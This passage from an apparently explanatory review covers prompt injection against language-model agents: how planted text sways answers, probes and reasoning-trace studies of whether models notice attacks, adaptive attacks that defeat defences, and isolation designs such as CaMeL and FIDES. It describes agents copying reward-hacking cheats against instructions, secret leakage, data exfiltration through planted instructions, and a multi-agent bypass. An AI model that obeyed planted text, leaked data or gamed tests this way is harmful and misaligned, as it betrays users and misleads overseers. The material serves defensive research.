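Cleaning nearly eliminated contamination in Slack because the conventions existed only as text. In the hospital systems, it removed a convention's description but left the stored code that applied it. A rounding rule may be a single function call, but a procedure shapes the whole program, which may be why procedural contamination barely fell. In the uncleaned eICU tests, 98 percent of the failures were wrong answers with no sign of an error. With MIMIC-III, 41 percent of the failures produced no answer, which a user would notice.

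Yang and colleagues chose conventions that would cause errors and paired them with related tasks, so the rates of 57 to 71 percent don't measure how often this happens in an ordinary office. The study is also a less clear case of influence without orders than its title suggests, because many of the conventions were instructions, such as one user's request to count microbiology cultures as lab tests. The agent erred by applying them to someone else, as in the batch of five strangers. In one Slack example, though, the agent itself decided to leave out messages containing links, the user approved, and the agent later did the same for another person.

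### Agents that copy a cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, offers a clearer case of influence without a command. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code failed. Agents could pass it only by writing code that exploited the test, which the instructions forbade. Working alone, 7 percent of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' code. When the record contained a cheat labelled as accepted, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

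The teammate's code contained no instruction to copy it, but across ten comparisons, seeing an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by about 119. This effect was far larger than that of the invented review on the odds for Hotel D.

Agents may have treated the label as permission, or the code may have shown them a method that worked. Vaid found evidence for both explanations. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when agents also read that an audit had reversed the acceptance, although the code stayed the same. When agents had no example to copy, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 who did not read this. But most agents also copied cheats labelled as rejected. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated.

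In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one. In a separate experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but adding a warning from an honest agent reduced that number to 12, and adding a second warning reduced it to 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid thinks differences in training may partly explain this. The fourth view predicts that a teammate's code can affect what an agent does, but it doesn't explain why the same record led almost every agent running one model to cheat and no agent running another.

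### Traces of a secret

Text can also affect an answer in ways too subtle for a reader to notice. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026), eight commercial models had a secret number in their context and an instruction never to reveal it. All eight refused when asked for it directly. The researchers then asked for harmless things, such as a list of numbers, and trained a separate model to guess the secret from the replies. In the best configurations, that model recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82 percent of four-digit secrets from Opus.

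The likely cause is that a model avoids writing the number it is protecting. Fairoze and colleagues measure this as

suppression = 1 − (how often the model writes the secret) / (how often it would by chance)

In a list of random two-digit numbers, each number should make up 1 percent of the entries. Opus had a suppression of 0.63, meaning its secret number appeared 63 percent less often than expected and made up about 0.37 percent of the entries. Given enough replies, an observer can identify the secret as the number that appears too rarely. More emphatic instructions to protect the secret made Opus avoid it more and so leak more.

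This is weaker support for the fourth view than it looks, even though the secret affected answers that had nothing to do with it. Fairoze and colleagues also put other numbers of the same length in the context, without telling the model to protect them, and guesses about those numbers were no better than chance. Only the number that came with an instruction leaked detectably, though the others may have left a trace too small to detect.

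A second experiment tested whether facts from a user's stored memories affected routine text that Opus wrote. A trained classifier predicted from the text whether the context had contained a particular fact. It flagged the fact in 64 percent of cases where the context contained it and in 32 percent where it didn't. A judge that checked only for explicit mentions did much worse, so some memories had affected the text without appearing in it. The experiment covered only one user's profile.

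### From a shift to a chosen outcome

An attacker usually wants a particular result. Suppose an assistant would add a certain link by accident once in 10,000 answers. To get the link into nine answers out of ten, the attacker would have to multiply the odds by about 90,000. The most effective CatAttack addition only doubled R1's error rate, and an irrelevant remark can't determine which wrong answer the model gives.

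Association can make a model favour a named hotel, but in Jiang and colleagues' experiments it made one known answer more likely than another. It doesn't explain why a model would add an unfamiliar web address to its answers to four strangers' arithmetic questions. Examples can shift an answer more precisely, as the regression attack shows, but that attack required the attacker to know the question. Vaid's agents took the general method from their teammates and wrote their own code.

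A command can produce a precise result because the model acts on what the sentence means. The paired prompts that Yue and Yao used to find interference heads are good evidence for this. Changing one word hardly affected a prompt's length or the associations it could trigger, yet the model wrote something different.

Fairoze and colleagues' experiments also support this. When they studied only harmless replies, they correctly guessed at most 41 percent of the digits in an eight-digit secret. To get a complete nine-digit Social Security number from an agent, they planted instructions that made it encode the digits in its output. They recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials on Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

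A supporter of the fourth view can reply that obeying a command is a pattern learned from training text, where requests usually come before text that fulfills them. That is true, but it makes the view compatible with almost any result. The view still doesn't explain why the same advice affects Gemini when presented as a demonstration but not as a document, or why one model copies a cheat that another reports. Those differences depend on how each model interprets the text and how it was trained to respond.

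The view is most useful for attacks that don't need such precision. A filter that removed every command from the context would still leave a teammate's accepted cheat and a glowing review of Hotel D. With four hotels to choose from, multiplying the odds of Hotel D by 13 is enough to make it the usual recommendation, so its owner doesn't need a factor of 90,000.

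## Do models miss the planted text, or notice it and follow it anyway?

The second and third views disagree about what happens inside a model when an attack succeeds. Suppose a hotel review contains an order to recommend Hotel D, and a booking assistant obeys it. The traveller gets the same answer whichever view is right. If models misjudge who is speaking, the assistant handled the order much as it would handle a request from the traveller. If models haven't learned which text to obey, the assistant may have registered that the order came from a review and carried it out anyway.

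Researchers can check a model's activations and written reasoning for signs that it recognizes planted text. "Recognition" here means only that something in the activations or reasoning distinguishes planted text from harmless text. If attacks succeed mainly because models mistake planted text for harmless text, these signs should be weak when attacks succeed and strong when they fail. If attacks succeed mainly because models notice the planted text and follow it anyway, the signs should often appear in successful attacks too.

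### A warning that never reaches the answer

A model's answer is a poor guide to recognition, because a model can register an attack without mentioning it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found such a case using a tool they call the Jacobian lens, which they describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens takes a vector from one of the model's layers and lists the words that the vector makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change to a token's vector would change the final layer's vectors at that token and all later ones, then averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

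J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying a vector by J_ℓ estimates what the vector usually contributes to the final layer. The model's normal output step then turns the result into a ranked list of words.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read search results that were a disguised attempt to manipulate it, the lens produced the words "injection" and "fake", although nothing in the text described them that way. One example can't show how often this happens or whether it affected what Claude did.

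Words from the lens might also just reflect a decision made elsewhere in the model. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports two tests of this in other cases. In one, researchers asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has. When they replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In the other, they switched off patterns such as "fake" and "fictional" during a staged test that tempts the model to commit blackmail. Sonnet 4.5 normally never does so in this test, but without those patterns it sometimes threatened blackmail. An internal suspicion can therefore affect behaviour, at least when the model suspects a test.

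### Attention to the instruction

A signal that takes less compute to measure is the attention from the prompt's last token to the user's instruction. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) found that during an attack, this attention moves from the original instruction to the planted one in certain attention heads, which the paper calls the distraction effect.

To find those heads, they had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and made a second copy of each with a blunt planted command at the end. For each head, they compared the attention share of the original instruction in the two sets. They kept a head if

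μ_normal − 4σ_normal > μ_attack + 4σ_attack

where μ is the average share and σ its standard deviation. Suppose a head gives the instruction 60 percent of its attention on clean text, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and 20 percent under attack, with a standard deviation of 4. Since 60 − 12 is greater than 20 + 16, the head qualifies. The focus score for a new prompt is the average share that the instruction receives from the chosen heads, and a low score signals an attack.

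Only about 0.3 percent of the heads in Llama 3 8B qualified. Those heads alone gave an AUROC of 0.986 on one set of attacks, compared with 0.821 for all heads. Across five small models and two sets of attacks, AUROCs ranged from 0.97 to 1.00. Longer documents lowered the score only slightly, so length alone doesn't explain the result. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) extends the method to agents and replaces its single cut-off with a trained classifier.

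Hung and colleagues also found that the types of attack with higher success rates drew more attention away from the original instruction, and they say this shift is why the model obeys the planted command. But we would expect the shift whether the model mistakes the command for the user's or recognizes that it isn't and follows it anyway, because the model has to read the command to carry it out. Attention is also an unreliable measure of influence, and a model might attend to a suspicious command before rejecting it.

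### Five signals on the same attacks

Testing the two predictions requires separating successful attacks from failed ones. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey did this for five internal signals on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They gave each model 2,000 prompts with planted text and 1,000 harmless ones. Every prompt contained a trusted task followed by external content, such as a support ticket or meeting notes.

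An attack counted as successful only if the response carried out the instruction in the planted text. Quoting the instruction, warning about it or refusing it didn't count. GPT-5.6 Luna judged each response twice, and a further pass settled disagreements and doubtful cases. The attacks succeeded 800 times on Qwen and 569 times on Gemma.

The five signals were:

- Attention Tracker, adapted to compare attention to the task with attention to the external content.
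- An exposure probe, trained on agent tasks to detect whether the latest tool result contains planted text.
- A role probe, which measured how much the external content resembled system text.
- The Jacobian lens, with a classifier trained on how strongly words related to attacks appeared.
- PIShield, a probe trained to tell prompts with planted instructions from clean ones, using the vector at the last token of the prompt.

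None of them was trained on attack outcomes. Each cell gives the AUROC for separating successful attacks from harmless prompts, then the AUROC for failed attacks.

| Signal | Qwen: successful, failed | Gemma: successful, failed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949, 0.691 | 0.887, 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873, 0.812 | 0.855, 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822, 0.631 | 0.802, 0.757 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753, 0.850 | 0.519, 0.788 |
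| PIShield | 0.637, 0.898 | 0.821, 0.980 |

The bottom two rows fit the idea that models don't notice the attacks they follow. On Qwen, PIShield scored a successful attack above a harmless prompt only 64 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a failed attack. On Gemma, the lens did little better than guessing on successful attacks. The exposure probe also detects planted text, but it did better on successful attacks than on failed ones, which suggests the opposite.

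Gupta and Tembey suggest that PIShield and the lens may detect that an instruction looks suspicious, which can help the model reject it. The other three signals may instead detect that the instruction is already shaping the response.

A simpler explanation is that the successful and failed attacks were worded differently. A crude demand for stored passwords is easier for a probe to detect than a subtle request, and easier for a model to refuse. PIShield would then do better on failed attacks even if its signal had no effect on the model's behaviour.

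The choice of attacks adds to this problem. To get more successes, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with versions that presented the planted instruction as authoritative, and kept the versions that worked. These replacements make up 7 percent of the successful attacks on Qwen but 41 percent of those on Gemma. They can't easily explain the whole pattern, because every signal favoured the same kind of attack on both models. Another weakness is that the lens's classifier also used the first 20 tokens of the response, which may already have been part of a refusal when an attack failed.

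The study covers only two fairly small models and one prompt format. Several methods also needed changes to fit that format, so the table can't show which method is best in its original setting.

### Predicting which attacks will work

A more direct approach is to train one probe to detect planted text and another to predict whether the model will obey it. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, did this with six open models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and four tasks, including translation and summarising. Both probes use the last prompt token's attention. For each head, if S_ins is the attention share of the trusted instruction and S_data that of the untrusted data, the probes receive

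ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data)

A head that gives 30 percent of its attention to the instruction, 20 percent to the data and the rest to role tags and similar tokens has a ρ of 0.6.

The presence probe, trained on both clean and attacked prompts, detected planted text with an average AUROC of 1.000 on every model. Among attacked prompts, its score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707. The outcome probe, trained only on attacked prompts labelled by result, reached 0.953. The outcome probe may partly have learned which types of attack tend to work, but the gap still shows that a probe can detect planted text perfectly and be a fairly weak predictor of whether the model will follow it.

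Results for different instruction templates support the same conclusion. With the plainest template, 178 of 500 attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded when the task was to classify text as positive or negative. With templates that repeated the task after the data and stated a safety rule, none of the 500 did. The presence probe flagged every attack that failed under either kind of template. The operator's instructions changed whether the model obeyed the planted text, but the text remained just as detectable. We would expect this if the problem were the model's priorities, although a stricter template might also make the source of the text clearer.

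Qin and colleagues argue that noticing an injection and obeying it are separate processes inside the model. On Qwen3-8B, their presence probe used about 10 attention heads per task and their outcome probe used 100 to 300, with little overlap. Some of the difference in number comes from the training settings, because they penalised the presence probe much more heavily for using many heads. Two probes can also use different heads because several heads carry the same information.

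An attack designed to fool the outcome probe shows that a high probe score isn't what causes the model to obey planted text. The attacker could see the probe's scores and adjusted the planted text to keep them low. Of 50 attacks, 45 succeeded, and the probe missed 12 of those. If a high score reflected something the model needed to obey, keeping the score low should have made those 12 attacks fail.

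### Reasoning that states the risk

The clearest evidence that models can notice planted text and still follow it comes from their written reasoning. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, developed the exposure probe that Gupta and Tembey later adapted. They recorded eight open models working as agents on AgentDojo and trained probes on each model's activations from just before it began to respond. The best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979 on attacks, task areas and system prompts that were all absent from training.

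Planted text was about equally easy to detect in the activations of Qwen3-8B (AUROC 0.976) and Kimi-K3 (0.977), a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Yet attacks succeeded 24.1 percent of the time on Qwen3-8B and only 1.5 percent on Kimi-K3, though Kimi-K3 faced a smaller set of tests. Easier detection therefore probably doesn't explain why Kimi-K3 is safer. The signal was also present in the base version of Qwen3-8B, before training to follow instructions, with an AUROC of 0.964.

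Dong and colleagues then examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just received planted text and the probe had flagged it. GPT-5.4 read the model's reasoning and next action at each turn and sorted them into three groups:

| What happened in the turn | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning recognised the risk, but the action was not a successful defence | 298 | 47.0% |
| The reasoning did not mention the risk | 196 | 30.9% |
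| The reasoning rejected the planted task, and the action did nothing to advance it | 140 | 22.1% |

A turn in the first row doesn't always mean that the model obeyed, because the attack could still fail later. But other figures in the study show that at least half of the turns in which Qwen3-8B recognised the risk without defending itself came from runs where the attack succeeded. Of the 140 defensive turns, 130 (92.9 percent) came from runs where the attack failed. Those 130 were 47.8 percent of all the turns from such runs, so the total was 272, and the other two groups contain only 142 of them. Even if all 142 were in the first row, the remaining 156 turns in that row would have come from runs where the attack succeeded.

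This is strong evidence that a model can recognize planted text and still follow it, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The 634 turns came from one small model, released in April 2025, facing especially difficult attacks. Dong and colleagues included only turns that the probe had flagged, so the sample left out any planted text the probe missed. GPT-5.4 also counted a remark about a conflict with the original task as recognition, even if the model never identified an attack in its reasoning.

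One experiment tested whether explicit reasoning could change the outcome. Whenever the probe flagged a turn, the model's reasoning began with a short passage saying that untrusted tool content might contain an unrelated task and that the model must not carry it out. On a set of difficult attacks, this lowered the success rate on Qwen3-8B from 47.2 to 2.9 percent without reducing the model's performance on ordinary tasks. Adding the passage to every turn lowered the rate to 3.6 percent, so the drop came mainly from the passage, not the probe. A general passage about safety lowered the rate only to 42.5 percent.

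Both views can explain this result, because the passage identifies the source of the planted text and also states which task to follow. The few attacks that still succeeded are more informative. In one, the user had asked for a French restaurant in Paris open on Sunday. After the warning, the model restated that task in its reasoning and chose a restaurant, but then emailed its notes to an outside address, as the attacker wanted.

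Dong and colleagues also investigated what the exposure probe was detecting. They inserted two-answer questions about 128 statements, such as one saying that a prompt injection was present, at the start of a model's reasoning and recorded the probability of each answer. They then checked which statements best matched the probe's scores and the presence of planted text. On Qwen3-8B, the best match was the statement that a tool's output contained a directive about how the model should respond. This is some evidence against the third view, because the statement correctly places the command in a tool result.

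For the three models with the lowest attack success rates, the best-matching statement was about the risk that planted instructions would influence the model's own response. Those models may be safer because they connect the planted text with what they are about to do. This is only a correlation across a few models, and it depends on which statements the researchers included.

### What else a probe might detect

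A probe that appears to detect attacks may instead be detecting the extra length or changed layout that comes with planted text. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, showed this using a model that operates websites from screenshots. Their probe separated clean screenshots from those with a malicious banner almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. When they replaced the banner's words with gibberish of the same length, the AUROC against clean screenshots was again 0.998. The same probe scored 0.489 at separating malicious banners from gibberish ones, which is no better than guessing.

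The probe did somewhat better against banners with harmless instructions, at 0.718, so it may have picked up some of the meaning. For attacks planted in a page's text, a simple classifier reached 1.000 using only four numbers about length and position. One of them, the difference in length from the clean version, is always zero for clean text, which guaranteed a perfect score. More worryingly, the probes for planted text tended to score harmless added text of similar length higher than the attacks. Li and colleagues tested mainly one model and had only 20 test runs, and they don't claim every probe has the same fault.

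A probe can also learn which dataset an example came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), Fomin tested detectors on 18 datasets, six of them entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a probe could do well by recognizing a dataset's style. According to Gupta and Tembey's summary of the study, probes did substantially worse on datasets left out of their training.

Dong and colleagues partly answer both criticisms. As they added training data, the gap between the probe's results on familiar and unfamiliar attacks narrowed, and a probe trained on AgentDojo reached 0.965 on two other benchmarks. These results make it less likely that the probe had memorised the style of one dataset, but it could still be using a shortcut that works on every benchmark, such as detecting any command inside a tool result, harmless or not. When Gupta and Tembey trained the exposure probe on AgentDojo and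 applied it to their own prompts, its overall AUROC was 0.836 on Qwen and 0.683 on Gemma.

These criticisms don't affect the evidence from written reasoning in the same way. A probe might react to length, but reasoning that describes a command as untrusted and unrelated to the user's task directly shows that the model recognized the command.

### Which predictions survive

The evidence rules out the simplest prediction of the third view, that recognition is always weak when an attack succeeds. Qwen3-8B sometimes stated the risk and then followed the planted text. Dong and colleagues had a language model keep rewriting planted text until it worked. On these successful attacks, the exposure probes' AUROCs were 0.999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.992 for Gemma-4-31B, although the rewriting wasn't designed to fool the probes.

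Some attacks may still succeed because the model doesn't recognise them. Qwen3-8B's reasoning didn't mention the risk in 30.9 percent of the flagged turns, and PIShield's signal was weaker for the attacks that worked. Steering a command's apparent author from a tool to the user made gpt-oss-20b much more likely to obey, so misjudging the source can also cause obedience in at least one model. As the second view predicts, Qwen3-8B can recognise an attack and still follow it, but nobody has established how often the strongest current models do this.

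A model might notice that a command in a tool result is suspicious and still give it some of the authority of a user's request. Gupta and Tembey measured suspicion and apparent role on the same attacks but reported the results separately, so their tables can't show how often the two coincided.

To separate the explanations, researchers would need to change the signal behind each one inside the model while keeping the text the same. They could start with attacks that a model obeys about half the time. In one set of runs, they would shift the planted command's apparent source from the user towards a tool. In another, they would strengthen the signal that an attack is present, without changing the apparent source. They would also need two controls: a random change of the same size and a change already known to affect obedience. Each document should also contain instructions that the user wants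 the model to follow, such as the steps for installing a program. Otherwise, a change that made the model ignore every instruction would look like a success.

If the main cause is that the model misjudges the source of the text, correcting the apparent source should stop it from following the planted command without affecting how it handles the installation steps. If the model fails to notice attacks, strengthening the warning signal should be enough to stop them. If neither change makes much difference but a clearer rule in the system prompt does, the model already had the information it needed but lacked the right priorities.

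## Does training stop the effect, or must the texts be kept apart?

A company that runs an assistant can defend it against planted text without knowing which explanation is right. It can choose a model trained to disregard such text, or keep the text out of the context that produces an answer. The first option leaves the rest of the product unchanged, so it is more attractive if the training works well enough.

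### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Developers often test a defence on attacks that are older than the defence itself, but a real attacker can adapt to it.

SecAlign's training stopped nearly all of the older attacks. In July 2025, *May I have your Attention?* reported new attacks that succeeded 75 percent of the time on a Mistral model and 57 percent of the time on a Llama 3 model, both trained with SecAlign. The attackers had a copy of the model's weights and knew the rest of the context, which someone planting a hotel review usually would not. But SecAlign's own tests gave attackers the same advantages, so the new attacks are a fair test of the original claim. The attacks also tended to succeed more often when the attacker could add more text, and web pages have little limit on length.

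In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. The success rate against Meta SecAlign, the improved version of SecAlign, was 96 percent, compared with 2 percent for the fixed attacks in AgentDojo. Against two defences that only change the prompt, by marking the untrusted text or repeating the user's task after it, the success rate rose from as low as 1 percent to above 95 percent. They also tested four detectors that screen text separately from the model, and attacks succeeded 71 percent of the time against the strongest.

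People did even better than the automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded in every one of a selected set of cases. The automated search succeeded in 69 percent of them.

The study shows that a determined attacker can get through, but it doesn't show how often attackers do. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and some of their attacks received the detector's confidence score after each try. They think detectors are still worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

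These results are strong evidence against training on examples of known attacks as a defense, but they don't rule out more demanding kinds of training. Image recognition went through the same cycle years earlier. The training that helped there included a continual search for new attacks on the model as it learned, but it protected only against the types of attack used in the search.

Newer models appear harder to attack. GPT-5.6 Luna resisted all the fixed attacks that Shilov and colleagues tried, but the attackers they trained in 2026 still got past it.

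### From one attempt to many

In OpenAI's own tests, indirect attacks on Luna succeeded 2.94 percent of the time. Whether such a rate is low enough depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

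| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If each attempt has a 2.94 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance down to 1 percent, a defence would need a success rate of about 0.01 percent per attempt.

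Real attempts are not independent. Suppose 1 percent of situations are always exploitable and the rest never are. The average success rate is 1 percent, but 100 attempts in a randomly chosen situation are no more likely to produce a success than one attempt. Repeated attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 helped less than the formula predicts, which suggests that real models are partly like this. However, an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

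If the attacker doesn't care who the victims are, it doesn't matter whether the attempts succeed independently. When 10,000 people's assistants read the same web page and the planted text has a 1 percent chance of working on each, the expected number of victims is 100, even if the successes are correlated.

A guarantee differs from even a very low rate of successful attacks because it covers every text an attacker could write, including texts nobody has tried. Noninterference, the condition that planted text doesn't change the answer at all, is such a guarantee, so tests on a finite number of attacks can't establish it. According to Nasr and colleagues, a test can at most fail to show that a defence is broken.

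### Separate calls for separate people

Isolation keeps planted text out of the model's context. The model computes its answer from its weights and its context, so the planted text can't affect the answer through the context. This guarantee doesn't rely on the model's judgement, and it holds for any model and any attacker.

For the five strangers in a batch, isolation means making five calls to the model instead of one. Suppose the shared preamble is 2,000 tokens long and each question is 100. The input costs are

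together: 2,000 + 5 × 100 = 2,500 tokens

apart: 5 × (2,000 + 100) = 10,500 tokens

The separate calls use 4.2 times as much input as the batch, but caching can avoid most of the extra processing. The preamble comes before the questions, so the server can compute its keys and values in the first call and reuse them in the other four, without including one stranger's question in another's call. Only 2,500 tokens then need fresh processing, the same as in the batch. If a service charged a tenth of the normal price for each cached token, the input for all five calls would cost as much as 3,300 ordinary tokens.

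Separate calls also avoid the loss of accuracy that comes with batching, although they don't protect against a poisoned cache of finished answers.

Isolation is therefore the obvious choice for batches, where one user's question shouldn't affect another's answer. It doesn't help the traveller choosing a hotel, because the assistant has to read the reviews to use them.

### One passage at a time

A system that has to answer from untrusted text can still limit how much any one passage contributes. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step finds passages and a model answers from them. The method, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers.

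The simplest way to combine the answers from separate passages is a vote. Suppose a traveller asks which of three airports is nearest to a hotel, and the attacker controls one of ten passages. If the other nine give five votes to airport A, three to B and one to C, the planted passage can raise B only to four, so A wins whatever the attacker writes. In general, the attacker can't change the result when the winner's lead among the other passages is larger than the number of planted ones.

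Voting fails on questions whose correct answers can be worded differently. For these questions, RobustRAG collects the keywords from each separate answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and drops the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages. In the main tests on short questions, a keyword had to appear in at least two of ten answers, so a keyword found only in the planted passage's answer was dropped.

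The attacker might still push a keyword over the threshold if exactly one honest answer contains it. Xiang and colleagues therefore ran the model on every combination of these borderline keywords and checked the worst answer. If that answer was correct, no single planted passage could make the system answer that question wrongly.

A second version combines probabilities for each token of the answer. The model computes the probability of every possible next token separately for each passage, and the software adds up each token's probabilities across the passages. One passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, so when the leading token is ahead by more than 1, an attacker who controls that passage can't change which token is chosen.

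Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 current-affairs questions, using the top ten Google results for each. With Mistral 7B and no attack, ordinary RAG answered 69 percent correctly and RobustRAG's keyword version 71 percent. The keyword version also guaranteed a correct answer to 38 percent of the questions, whatever single passage an attacker planted. On multiple-choice questions, where voting works, RobustRAG answered 81 percent correctly and guaranteed 71 percent.

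In actual attacks with planted instructions, the model gave the attacker's answer to 66 to 97 percent of short questions with ordinary RAG, and to 5 to 15 percent with RobustRAG. Some attacks still work because RobustRAG requires fewer mentions of a keyword when few passages contain an answer. If only five of the ten passages do, it accepts a keyword that is mentioned once.

The method made answers 1.16 to 3.65 times slower. The slowdown was less than tenfold because each call reads only one short passage. The method reduced accuracy only slightly on most question sets, but more on longer writing. For short biographies, the average score given by a judge model fell from 78.4 out of 100 to 64.8 with keywords, or to 71.2 with the better of two settings for combining probabilities.

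The models are old, so these percentages would be different today, but the arithmetic behind the guarantee applies to any model, provided the attacker controls only a few passages. When Xiang and colleagues let the attacker control five of the ten, the method could guarantee nothing. This limits its use for hotel reviews, because an owner who can post one review can often post ten. The method is also better suited to questions that a single passage can answer than to those that require comparing passages, such as which of four hotels is best.

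### Fixing the plan first

Assistants that can act need another kind of protection, because planted text might make them send a message or move money. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the set of possible actions before any model reads untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL as splitting the work between two models, an idea of Willison's. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material but has no tools, and the planning model never receives its output.

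Suppose a user asks the assistant to send a colleague a Slack message summarising all job applicants. The program fetches the records, has the quarantined model summarise them, and sends the summary. If an applicant has planted an instruction to email the records to an outside address, the instruction can't work because the program has no step that sends an email.

Ordinary software runs the program. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the software also records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records against a policy before every tool call. A policy might block a message to anyone who isn't allowed to read the data in it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a formal version of the guarantee for such systems: changes to data labelled untrusted can't influence any value the system treats as trusted.

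The guarantee protects the assistant's actions much better than what it tells people. The quarantined model still reads the applicants' records, so planted text can make the summary sent to Julie praise one applicant. If a traveller only asks which hotel to choose, the quarantined model reads all the reviews together, and Hotel D's owner has about as much influence over the answer as before.

Untrusted data can also affect which of the planned steps run. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for everything that might appear there. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four for AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never ran. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and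 the agent clicked on the advertisement because its plan included a step for closing such notices.

On OSWorld, a standard set of computer tasks, the design kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports a 67 percent completion rate on AgentDojo and says that the second model roughly doubles the number of calls. Tallam and Miller work for a security company and were proposing their own additions to CaMeL. They point out that CaMeL trusts the user's request, which may contain text that somebody tricked the user into pasting.

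The guarantee can fail when agents that are each secure work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave the request about job applicants to a system of three agents, all running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The coordinating agent got the records from a database agent and had them summarised without reading them. It then put the summary into a written request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the request as coming from its user. The planner read the planted instruction in the summary and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outside address.

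Their fix sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, so the receiving planner never reads the values. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with each agent protected separately, and 0.0 percent with the fix. The 0.2 percent average barely reflects the structural flaw that the applicant attack exploited. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

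### Following untrusted data through the system

CaMeL's planner has to write the whole program in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible system, FIDES, whose planner chooses one action at a time. FIDES labels every piece of data and works out the label of anything derived from it.

One label records whether the data is trusted. If a model's context contains any untrusted text, everything the model writes counts as untrusted. The other label records who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read text based on both. Before each important action, ordinary software checks the labels and blocks the action if, for instance, the decision to take it depended on untrusted text.

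An agent that read every email directly would soon be unable to do anything important. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in named variables, which the planner can pass to a tool without reading. When the planner needs information from a hidden email, it can query a quarantined model whose answer is restricted. To decide whether to create a calendar entry, for example, it needs only a yes or no on whether the email contains a meeting request. An attacker can still make that answer wrong, but can't use a yes or no to pass the planner a new instruction.

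Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive to aim for, because it would essentially stop an agent from doing anything publicly visible after reading anything secret. FIDES instead blocks direct flows of secret data, so an observer may still learn something from which actions the agent takes. Tallam and Miller describe such a leak for CaMeL. If a secret number determines how many times a program fetches a web page, anyone who reads the server's log can learn the number.

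Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either, so the guarantee comes from the checks. Hiding the data mainly lets the agent complete more tasks when the checks are on. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

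| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

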